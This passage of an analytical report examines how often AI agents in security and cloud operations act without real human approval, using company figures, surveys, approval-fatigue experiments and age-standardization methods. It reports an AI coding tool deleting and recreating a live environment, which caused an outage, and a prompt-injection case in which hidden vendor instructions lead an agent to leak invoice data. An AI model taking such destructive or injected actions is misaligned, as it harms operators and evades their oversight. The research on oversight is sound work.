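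Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. It can't test the second explanation with this sample because it can't see how experienced its customers' users are. A SOC might show the opposite pattern if it lets agents handle simple phishing emails alone but requires a person for anything complicated.

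### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. By default, the user must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the terms used here, these users replace per-action approval with standing approval and keep something like a veto. Not every interruption is a veto, however. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another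 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Claude's own pauses are also a poor measure of approval. Only 11% of them were to get approval or confirmation before taking an action, and Claude more often paused to offer a choice between approaches. A company that counted every pause as a human decision on an action would overstate its oversight several times over.

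The 40% is a share of sessions, and converting it to a share of actions requires knowing how many actions each kind of session contains. In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, 40 run on full automatic approval. If those 40 contain 100 actions each and the other 60 contain 10 approved actions each, 87% of the actions ran without approval. If the two action counts are swapped, the share is 6%. The first case seems more likely, since a person who has to approve every action will probably get through fewer, but Anthropic doesn't report how the actions are divided between the two groups.

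It is also unclear how much any one person's use of automatic approval changes with experience. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to use automatic approval from the start.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit if regulators agreed. Its data show that users interrupt agents, but not how many harmful actions those users caught or missed.

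### Tools that agents install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) avoids depending on a single AI company by studying tools instead of calls. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and used Claude to sort them into tools for perceiving (reading data), reasoning, and acting. Fourteen people with graduate degrees each checked 100 labels and agreed with 81% of them.

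Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, which could be matched to only about a fifth of the servers. A download shows that somebody installed a server and its tools, but not which of those tools an agent called. The tools an agent has can differ greatly from the ones it calls. Nearly all calls by Somarouthu's operations agent at Amazon are reads, even though it can do other things. An agent could install a server with nine tools for changing cloud settings and one for listing them, and only ever use the listing tool.

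Stein's category of action is also broader than the one used here. It includes controlling a web browser, and the growth came largely from general-purpose tools of that kind. An agent that clicks through a dashboard to read a graph is using an action tool, even though it hasn't changed the state of anything.

The study is better evidence of what agents could do than of what they did. Stein says that autonomy depends on how people configure an agent, not on which tools it has. Because 90% of the downloads are software-related, the sample overrepresents programmers even more than Anthropic's does.

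### Facebook's network repairs in 2018

Operators have published shares that are much closer to the subject. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018), one of the best sources, reported how often software at Facebook, now Meta, repaired faulty network equipment by itself in the month from April 1, 2018. Rack switches connect the servers in one rack, fabric switches connect the racks, and core devices connect whole data centers.

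| Device | Failures fixed by software | Average wait for repair | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switches | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.91 seconds |
| Fabric switches | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.45 seconds |
| Core devices | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

Rule-based automation fixed 99.7% of rack switch failures without a person, years before anyone connected a language model to a network. Half of the repairs consisted of turning a port off and on again, and another third restarted a configuration service and reconnected to the device. If an AI vendor reported the same rate for its agents today, it would only match what simple scripts had already achieved.

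Engineers had given each kind of repair a priority from 0 to 3, and the software scheduled repairs by priority. A fabric switch could therefore wait three days for a repair that took under five seconds, but it wasn't waiting for anyone's approval. The engineers' decision about priorities was part of a standing approval.

Meza and colleagues define their ratio as issues repaired by the software divided by all issues, whereas most company figures lack a proper definition. But for 4.5% of the failures the software handled, the repair was only to collect details about a broken fan and alert a technician. For another 4.0%, in which a whole device had stopped responding, it was to assign the job to a technician. If those 8.5% don't count as fixed, the software can have fixed at most 91.5% overall. That would match the table only if about a third of all failures were on core devices, and Facebook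 installed only eight of those in each data center. More likely, the ratio counts some handovers to people as repairs, unless the breakdown and the table cover different sets of failures.

The figure for core devices was lower, at 75%, because many of them ran vendors' software that didn't work with Facebook's repair system. It isn't a sign that engineers wanted more control over important equipment.

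### Incidents in Microsoft's clouds

The Azure networking group that reported the 96.6% figure for "qualified incidents" has a second paper about the same kind of system, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026). The paper gives a rate of over 90% for well-understood failures, and its description of how the agents work explains why the rate is so high.

An intake agent reads each new incident and decides whether it is one that the system can resolve by itself, so the system being measured helps to choose its own denominator. Suppose 1,000 incidents arrive, the intake agent accepts 500 and the other agents resolve 460 of those. The success rate is 92%. If the intake agent becomes pickier, accepting 400 and leaving the others to resolve 390, the rate rises to 97.5% while the number of incidents resolved without a person falls from 460 to 390. (These numbers are invented.)

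A second mechanism has the same effect. The system automatically cuts the agents' authority over any category of incident in which they fail too often. This is a sensible safety measure, but it also removes the worst results from any later figure that covers only the categories where agents may act. Malik acknowledges that the system handles only a subset of incident types and that unusual failures still go to people.

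The same paper is unusual in giving a figure for mistakes. In fewer than 5% of cases, the system took a corrective action when none was needed, though Malik reports no effect that customers could see. Those actions count toward the unapproved share if nobody approved them, so a rise in the share could partly reflect unnecessary actions.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's incident tickets in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They gathered hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI from June 2020 to February 2024, then selected severe ones with a detailed explanation of the cause. Two of the researchers read these and sorted them by hand according to what ended the problem, and their classifications agreed closely.

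| What ended the incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Improvised fix | 22.4% |
| Recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% |
| Infrastructure fix, such as a restart or added capacity | 12.1% |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Code fix | 7.6% |

Almost a fifth of these severe incidents went away without anyone fixing them, for instance because the service kept retrying until it worked. These were real problems, since the researchers had already removed false alarms. Microsoft's "up to 50%" for Azure SRE Agent might include similar faults. If the proportion is the same for the incidents that agent works on, which is far from certain, up to 20 of the 50 percentage points could be faults that needed no action.

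The categories describe the remedy and not who applied it, so the other 80% isn't a share of fixes that people approved. An engineer may have started a rollback by hand, or a deployment system may have triggered it when error rates rose. Recording who or what applied each fix would have required one more column in the researchers' spreadsheet. The information may well be in the tickets, which often contain the engineers' discussion.

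Chen and colleagues also note that the incidents they studied may be unrepresentative, partly because Microsoft's automated tools deal with some problems before customers notice them. The data omit any successful automatic fixes that never became tickets, so they will tend to make automation look less common than it is. The paper gives no absolute numbers because of company policy, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 19.7%.

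### Few published systems have made changes in tests

Two surveys from 2026 found very few academic papers with controlled measurements of what agents do when they are allowed to act.

Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two could make changes. One of them, Nissist, was tested with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. It carries out the steps that its software supports and leaves the rest to the engineer. The other, STRATUS, can undo its own changes, but it was tested on benchmarks and not on a live service. None of the 22 was evaluated at the level where a system proposes an action, a person approves it and the system then carries it out, which is the arrangement most security teams say they use. This literature therefore contains no data on how often people approve the proposed actions.

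In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, starting from 4,886 records on network and IT operations and ending with 13 operational systems built on language models. Eight only read data or gave advice. The other five could draft changes or make limited ones, and four of them carried out some action. Seven of the 13 had evidence from real operations, but six of those seven only read data or gave advice. No study tested the full sequence in which an agent proposes a change, an independent checker reviews it, the agent makes it, and the system rolls it back if it goes wrong.

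The two surveys probably include some of the same systems, so their counts shouldn't be added together. They also lag behind practice because, as Bilal and colleagues say, companies describe some of their agents only in engineering posts or product documents, or not at all. Almost no one has measured the consequences of agents' changes under controlled conditions, but this scarcity of tests isn't evidence that agents rarely make changes at work.

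The exception is Narya, an older and narrower system that predicts failures and takes a small set of preventive steps. It is the one system Zhao and colleagues found in the wider literature with a direct comparison of outcomes in production, which lasted fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to the limited range of actions, so a general-purpose agent may be harder to measure in the same way.

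### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

When an agent breaks something, the public sometimes learns which specific action it took, a detail none of the percentages provide. The best-known case in cloud operations involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, and a disruption in December 2025.

The Financial Times reported, in a story carried by The Standard, that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. The story cites people familiar with the matter, who also described a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

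Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It told reporters that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder, and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

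These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because loose permissions may have allowed the deletion and the agent may still have chosen to carry it out. In its remark about coincidence, Amazon also conceded that an AI tool was involved, so it is hard to doubt that an agent took part in a damaging change to a live system.

Whether anyone approved the deletion is much less clear. Amazon said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". The engineer may have approved a request to delete the environment, which would make the deletion an approved action. Or the engineer may have turned the requests off, or agreed to a general plan that didn't mention deletion, which would make it unapproved. Permissions don't settle the question, because they determine what a tool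 can do, not whether it asked first. The deletion, one of the most widely reported agent actions of the year, therefore can't be classified as approved or unapproved.

Even with that resolved, calculating a share requires the total number of actions, not just one incident. One bad deletion would imply a much lower error rate if Kiro made a million changes inside Amazon that month than if it made two hundred. Amazon's defense has the same problem. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking that claim would require the number of changes and mistakes made with and without AI, and Amazon's published reply includes none of these numbers.

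*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) brings together 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Azure and Google Workspace, 832 of which describe how the problem ended. A researcher could use them to calculate how often software acted without approval, but even with this many reports the result would be misleading, because companies write them when something has gone visibly wrong and not when a restart at 3 a.m. works.

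In the one month for which the study by Meza and colleagues gives repair figures, software fixed 99.7% of rack switch failures in Facebook's network. Most of the study, however, rests on thousands of internal incident reports, which cover the failures that the repair software had neither detected nor fixed. Someone who had only those reports would conclude that people repaired nearly everything in the network.

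## Whether a recorded approval reflects a human decision

Even if Amazon's logs showed that an engineer approved Kiro's deletion, they wouldn't show whether the engineer had read the request. Every per-action approval counts as a human decision when the unapproved share is calculated. If people click "approve" without looking, the share understates how often software acts without a human decision.

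### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers studied this problem in aviation and other monitoring work long before AI agents existed. Complacency means watching a system less closely because it usually works. Automation bias means relying too much on a system's output and discounting evidence against it. The usual starting point is Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. *In Automation We Trust* (2020) summarizes the review as finding that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

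*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, such as when an analyst isolates a healthy laptop because the software wrongly flagged it as infected, and errors of omission, such as when an analyst overlooks an infected laptop because the software raised no alert.

An approval may also reflect how much work a refusal would take. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labeling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Approval prompts often have the same imbalance, because approving takes one click while refusing may leave the engineer to fix the fault by hand.

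### Experiments with faulty requests

Three experiments from 2026 tested whether people refuse requests that they should refuse. None of them used cloud operators or security analysts.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each session, the company replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run.

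In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. Different groups saw different amounts of information.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, 34 people decided on every action.

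| Experiment | People | Faulty requests approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 86.4% | – |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt explaining the consequence | 20 | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds (median) |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 40.3% | about 8 seconds (mean) |

Anthropic's testers probably did worst partly because they saw only one dangerous command among many routine ones. Real operations probably resemble that test more than an experiment in which half the requests are malicious. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they weren't working on their own systems, and an engineer whose live database was at risk might be more careful.

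People who read a prompt carefully can also approve something they shouldn't if the prompt leaves out information they need. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The ordinary prompt shows neither the user's restriction nor where the file came from. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same problem in 31 of 290 user reports, where prompts showed a command but not its effect. One such command ran a setup script, so approving it meant approving whatever the script contained.

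Yan's 40.3% doesn't measure only inattention either. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. They seem to have read the requests and liked some of the extra actions.

### Approvals in daily work

Almost all the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from software developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. These users evidently don't agree to everything, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

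*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so they may be more careful with the requests that matter most to this report.

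*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the risk may not be enough to change the habit.

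People may underreport careless approvals, so records of what they did are valuable. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents may have improved.

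### A trial with security analysts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, where Bono works. Each analyst classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, marking one harmless email as malicious and one malicious email as harmless.

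When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed, while 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. That may be right, but the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the trial can't rule out a sizable effect from seeing the verdict.

In the other, much clearer result, 46% of the analysts who saw the agent wrongly call a malicious email harmless missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. The order of the emails also differed between these groups, but the verdict probably explains most of the gap. Deferring to the verdict was partly sensible, because Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

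A "malicious" verdict usually leads to an action, such as removing the email, while a "harmless" verdict leads to closing the alert. The trial therefore raises more concern about reviews of closed alerts than about approvals of actions. Even so, analysts failed to catch more than half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts.

A session of 25 emails also can't show how analysts behave after six months with an agent. Bilal and colleagues reviewed AI in network and IT operations in 2026 and found no study mainly about the long-term human factors of a deployed language-model agent. In some studies, the engineers responsible for an incident rated whether an agent's diagnosis seemed correct or readable, but those ratings don't measure fatigue or automation bias. Anyone who needs a rate of unexamined approvals for a SOC or a cloud team has to measure it there or use one from coding.

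### Correcting the unapproved share

Let u be the unapproved share and e the fraction of approvals that people gave without examining the request. Then:

share with no real human decision = u + (1 − u) × e

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company takes 1,000 actions, of which 400 (40%) run without approval, and that people approve 180 of the other 600 (30%) without examining them. Then 580 actions, or 58%, run without a real human decision.

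This assumes that software proposed all 600 actions. Actions that people carry out by hand also count as approved, but they need no correction. If 200 of the 600 were manual, the correction would apply only to the other 400. People would have approved 120 of those without looking, and the corrected share would be 52%.

Counting actions approved without examination as unapproved can reverse a comparison between firms. Suppose one firm requires approval for every action, all of them proposed by software, and its staff examine half of the requests. Its unapproved share is zero before the correction and 50% after it. A second firm lets software take 40% of actions alone, and its staff examine 90% of the rest. Its share rises from 40% to 46%. Staff at the second firm therefore examine a larger share of the software's actions, even though its recorded unapproved share is higher.

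### Estimating how many approvals are unexamined

Decision time is the easiest measure to collect. Nobody can read a long command in half a second, so a count of very fast approvals gives a rough minimum for e. But an engineer who has been working on a fault for an hour may already know the right fix when the prompt appears, and can properly approve it in one second.

A slow approval doesn't show that someone reviewed the request carefully, either. In Yu and colleagues' study, reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, while they commented less. The proposals were probably waiting in a queue. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a full chronological log took longer than people who saw an explanation of the consequence (38.6 seconds against 33.2), but approved slightly more malicious requests.

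Seeded faults, which are bad proposals planted among real ones, test attention more directly. Suppose people who don't examine a request always approve it, and people who do examine it catch a fraction d of the faults. If c is the fraction of seeded faults that people refuse, then c = (1 − e) × d, which gives:

e = 1 − c / d

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If everyone who examined such a command would refuse it, 86% of the commands went unexamined. If only half would, the figure is 73%. If the danger was so subtle that careful reviewers would catch it only 13.6% of the time, the testers could have examined every command. Estimating the unexamined share therefore requires knowing how hard the danger was to spot.

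Bono's control group provides a rough value for d. Without AI, analysts caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent called harmless, and they caught 54% when they saw its wrong verdict. The formula gives an e of about 35%. However, some of those analysts may have studied the email and let the verdict persuade them. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

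A seeded faulty action must be unable to run even if somebody approves it. Staff who know about the test may become more alert, which makes ordinary approvals look better than they are. A reviewer who refuses everything will catch every fault, so the test must also count refusals of good proposals.

*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, proposes a test that counts both. The planted faults include hidden changes to a command and misleading summaries. In one version, the person can approve only after typing a prediction of what the agent will do. The pilot uses high school computer science classes, and the published abstract gives no results. Typing a prediction probably makes people pay more attention, so it may work better as a safeguard than as a measure of everyday approvals.

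The refusal rate is the least informative measure. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them bad. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 20 has a refusal rate of 2%, but so does one who refuses 20 at random and probably catches none of the bad ones. Changes in the rate over time are just as ambiguous. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% approval in Claude Code, so the refusal rate seems to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have started making better requests.

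### The dispute over per-action approval

Resilient Cyber argues that per-action approval no longer works as designed, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic responded by having an automated check decide which actions may run, and made this the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Actions the check allows run without per-action approval, so the change should raise the unapproved share even if it makes users safer.

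Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Others who doubt per-action approval suggest auditing a sample of actions afterward, as Ghanem does for work inside an action envelope. For example, if each approval takes 8 seconds, 500 approvals take about 67 minutes, which is enough time for 13 five-minute audits. A random sample of 13 has a 2.6% chance of including one particular bad action, and the audit would come too late to stop it. Even approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have a better chance of stopping it. But if the same fault affects 10% of the actions, the sample has about a 75% chance of revealing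 it, and the company can then fix the cause. Audits are therefore more useful for frequent errors that can be repaired, while approvals are more useful for rare errors that nobody can undo.

A weak approval check can still stop some errors. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while a group that wrote standing rules in advance blocked about 40%. The comparison isn't a fair test of standing approval, because 114 of the second group's 140 rules required the agent to ask, and people then approved most of its requests.

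In Bono's trial, analysts who reviewed the agent's decisions caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly called harmless. Without a review, they would have caught none. Bono still recommends letting the agent close the reports it considers harmless, since analysts tend to agree with it. Whether review is worth the analysts' time depends on how often the agent is wrong.

A weak check adds much less when a good automated one is already in place. Anthropic's automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Human approval may also fail when attackers target the reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

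The other argument for approval is that it makes somebody responsible. Ghanem holds that current governance rules don't let companies delegate accountability to a machine, and a named approver gives investigators someone to question. But an engineer who gets 400 prompts in a shift can't examine them all, so a log with their name on every approval may mostly show whom to blame. Bilal and colleagues place responsibility with the owner of the deployment, who decides how much authority the agent has and how the approval step works.

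The two sides disagree less about the most dangerous actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Those changes would include many of the restarts, rollbacks and deletions that cloud teams are now considering handing to agents.

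## Why figures from different firms cannot be compared

Companies' unapproved shares can't be compared, even if approvals are careful, because companies count different units and do different mixes of work. Careful approvals would only make each company's own share more meaningful. Even a single security team can truthfully report anything from 5% to 90% for the same month.

### One operator, one month

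A hypothetical security team's tools raise 100,000 alerts in a month (all numbers here are invented). Software closes 90,000 as noise and groups the other 10,000 into 2,000 cases, of which 400 are real incidents. In 60 of these incidents, a fixed rule isolates the infected laptop without waiting for human approval. An AI agent closes those 60 cases and 980 false alarms, and analysts handle the rest.

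Over the month, the team and its software take 5,000 actions, mostly email quarantines, and 4,000 of them run without approval. Only 500 of the 5,000 are high-impact, such as disabling an account or isolating a server, and 25 of those run without approval.

| What the team counts | Calculation | Share without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed | 90,000 of 100,000 | 90% |
| Actions | 4,000 of 5,000 | 80% |
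| Cases closed | 1,040 of 2,000 | 52% |
| Confirmed incidents contained | 60 of 400 | 15% |
| High-impact actions | 25 of 500 | 5% |

The team's manager could also tell a survey firm that AI acts only with human approval. This would be accurate if fixed rules took all 4,000 of the unapproved actions and the AI agent could close cases but had to ask before changing anything. The matching answer in Darktrace's survey would be that AI "can take action with human approval", which 70% of respondents chose. Counting only the AI agent's actions would give an unapproved share of zero.

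A single change can also affect these percentages differently. If the team starts requiring approval for all containment, and each of the 60 containments was a single action, the incident figure falls from 15% to zero but the action figure falls only from 80% to 78.8%. If the team instead turns off a faulty detection rule that produced 50,000 of the alerts closed as noise, the alert figure falls from 90% to 80% and the other two figures stay the same.

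### Same policy, different work

Two companies can count the same thing in the same way and still report very different shares, because their work differs. Suppose an office company and a web hosting company both leave 90% of low-risk actions and 10% of high-risk actions unapproved. At the office company, 90% of actions are low-risk, mostly email quarantines. The hosting company changes servers all day, so its actions are half low-risk and half high-risk. If w is the low-risk fraction of a company's actions, then:

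unapproved share = w × (low-risk share) + (1 − w) × (high-risk share)

This comes to 82% for the office company (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%) and 50% for the hosting company. A reader would probably conclude that the office company trusts its software more, even though both companies have the same policy.

A stricter company can even report a higher share of actions taken without human approval. If the office company tightens its rules so that only 80% of low-risk and 5% of high-risk actions go ahead without approval, it is stricter than the hosting company in both classes. It still reports 72.5% overall, compared with the hosting company's 50%.

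Anthropic's rates of human involvement are 87% for calls on the simplest tasks, 67% for calls on complex ones and 73% overall. These rates suggest how much the mix of tasks could affect a firm's overall figure. If every call belonged to one of those two groups, which is a simplification, 30% of the calls would be simple. Doubling that share to 60% would raise the overall rate to 79%, even if nobody supervised the agents more closely.

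Public health statisticians have had a method for this problem since 1841, because older populations have higher death rates than younger ones. Curtin and Klein's *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, a 1995 guide from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), compares two hypothetical communities. Community A has the lower death rate at every age, but its overall rate is higher, at 50 per 1,000 against 40, because 60% of its people are 65 or older, compared with 10% in community B.

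Comparing the groups one by one is the most reliable remedy. With many groups, this produces too many numbers to follow, so statisticians also reweight, applying each community's rates to the same standard population. In this example, reweighting restores the right order, with 42 deaths per 1,000 for community A and 52 for community B. The same method works for the invented companies, using a common mix of 70% low-risk and 30% high-risk actions.

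| Company | Low-risk actions unapproved | High-risk actions unapproved | Reported share | Share at the common mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office company, original rules | 90% | 10% | 82% | 66% |
| Hosting company | 90% | 10% | 50% | 66% |
| Office company, stricter rules | 80% | 5% | 72.5% | 57.5% |

The 66% is useful only for comparison with other shares that use the same mix, and it doesn't describe what happened at either company. The choice of mix also affects the size of the gap. According to NCHS's *Age Adjustment*, replacing the 1940 standard population with the 2000 one lowered the ratio of Black to white mortality in the United States from 1.6 to 1.4, because the newer standard gives more weight to older people, among whom the difference is smaller.

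Reweighting to a common mix of actions can rank two companies differently depending on the mix chosen if one is looser with low-risk actions and stricter with high-risk ones. Suppose one company takes 95% of low-risk actions and 2% of high-risk actions without human approval, and another takes 70% and 30%. If 90% of actions are low-risk, their overall shares are 85.7% and 66%. If only 20% are low-risk, the shares are 20.6% and 38%. Curtin and Klein, writing about death rates, advise against using a single summary number in such cases. They also suggest a very rough minimum of 25 deaths in total before adjusting. By that standard, a small company with eight unapproved actions a month would have to combine several months of data.

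A company may publish its mix of actions and its total number of unapproved actions, but not the share of each class that went unapproved. A reader can then calculate how many unapproved actions the company would have had with a reference group's shares. For example, if the reference group takes 90% of its low-risk actions and 10% of its high-risk actions without approval, a company that takes 500 of each would have 500 unapproved actions at those shares. If it actually has 400, that is 20% fewer than the reference group would have with the same work.

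Sophos, Lumu and Microsoft's Azure networking group haven't published even their mix of actions. The Azure group probably could, since Malik describes a system that classifies each action as read-only, low-risk, high-risk or destructive before allowing it.

### The published figures side by side

SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds* reports on a survey from Kai, a security firm that sells automated remediation. Of 500 CISOs, 32% said their organizations permit it. The survey was about vulnerability management, which means finding and fixing known weaknesses, for instance by installing a patch.

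| Source and figure | Unit | Denominator | Population | Period | Origin of the data | What "without a human" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 52% | Case | All MDR cases | 40,000 customers | 12 months, published 2026 | Company records | AI closed the case with no human intervention required |
| Lumu, 45.3% | Incident | Incidents that Lumu's software had confirmed | Autopilot customers, number not given | 12 months to March 2026 | Company records | Autopilot closed the incident by itself |
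| Malik, 96.6% | Incident | "Qualified" incidents | One Azure networking group | Part of an 18-month project | Operator's records | Agents resolved the incident |
| Microsoft, "up to 50%" | Incident | Over 1.5 million processed, or some part of them | Over 3,000 internal services | To August 2026, no start date | Company records | The agent resolved the incident |
| Meza and colleagues, 99.7% | Equipment failure | Rack switch failures | Facebook's data centers | One month from April 1, 2018 | Operator's records | Software made the repair, which may include some handovers to technicians |
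| Anthropic, 27% | Tool call, reads included | 998,481 sampled calls | Customers of its public API | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude's reading of transcripts | No person visibly involved |
| Darktrace, 14% | Respondent | All 1,540 respondents | Security staff in 14 countries | October to November 2025 | Online survey | AI can act independently, including some remediation |
| Kohgadai, 43% | Respondent | About 100 AI users | Security leaders and practitioners | Published August 2026 | Survey | AI executes low-risk or medium-risk actions automatically |
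| Pulumi, 19% | Respondent | 510 engineers | Mostly software companies | Published 2026 | Survey | AI agents may change production autonomously |
| SecurityInfoWatch on Kai, 32% | Respondent | 500 CISOs | Companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in four markets | June 2026 | Survey | The organization permits automated remediation |

These ten figures make 45 pairs. In 29 of them, the units are too different to compare, as with a share of survey respondents and a share of incidents, and nobody has published the data needed to convert one into the other. That leaves 16 pairs, ten among the five figures for cases, incidents and failures, and six among the four surveys.

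Buyers are most likely to compare Sophos's 52% with Lumu's 45.3%, since both companies sell security services. But Sophos's cases include false alarms, while Lumu counts only incidents its software has already confirmed. The invented team closed 52% of its cases without a person but contained only 15% of its confirmed incidents that way, so counting cases instead of confirmed incidents can change the figure by far more than the seven points between the two companies. Lumu may therefore automate more than Sophos despite its lower figure.

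When grading the evidence for AI systems, Zhao and colleagues credit only the component that was evaluated. By that standard, neither company's figure supports a claim about containment.

The figures for network repairs look more alike, at 96.6% for Azure and 99.7% for Facebook, and both come from operators' own records. Facebook's figure covers one type of device, while Azure's covers routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls, but only the categories of incident that the group had cleared for its agents. A Facebook failure might be one faulty port, whereas an Azure incident might involve many devices. The three-point difference therefore isn't evidence that Facebook's rules did better than Azure's agents. Microsoft's "up to 50%" is a maximum, so a reader can't rank it against any of the other four.

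Darktrace's 14% and Kai's 32% come from surveys about eight months apart, but they don't show that permission to act alone more than doubled in that time. Comparing only CISOs narrows the gap to 14 points, because 18% of Darktrace's CISOs reported high autonomy. That gap is too large to be chance, but the surveys asked about different work. Darktrace asked about AI in the SOC, while Kai asked about automation in vulnerability management, where a scheduled job that installs patches would count. The respondents' employers also differ. Kai's respondents work at companies with high revenue, while 61% of Darktrace's work at organizations with fewer than 5,000 people.

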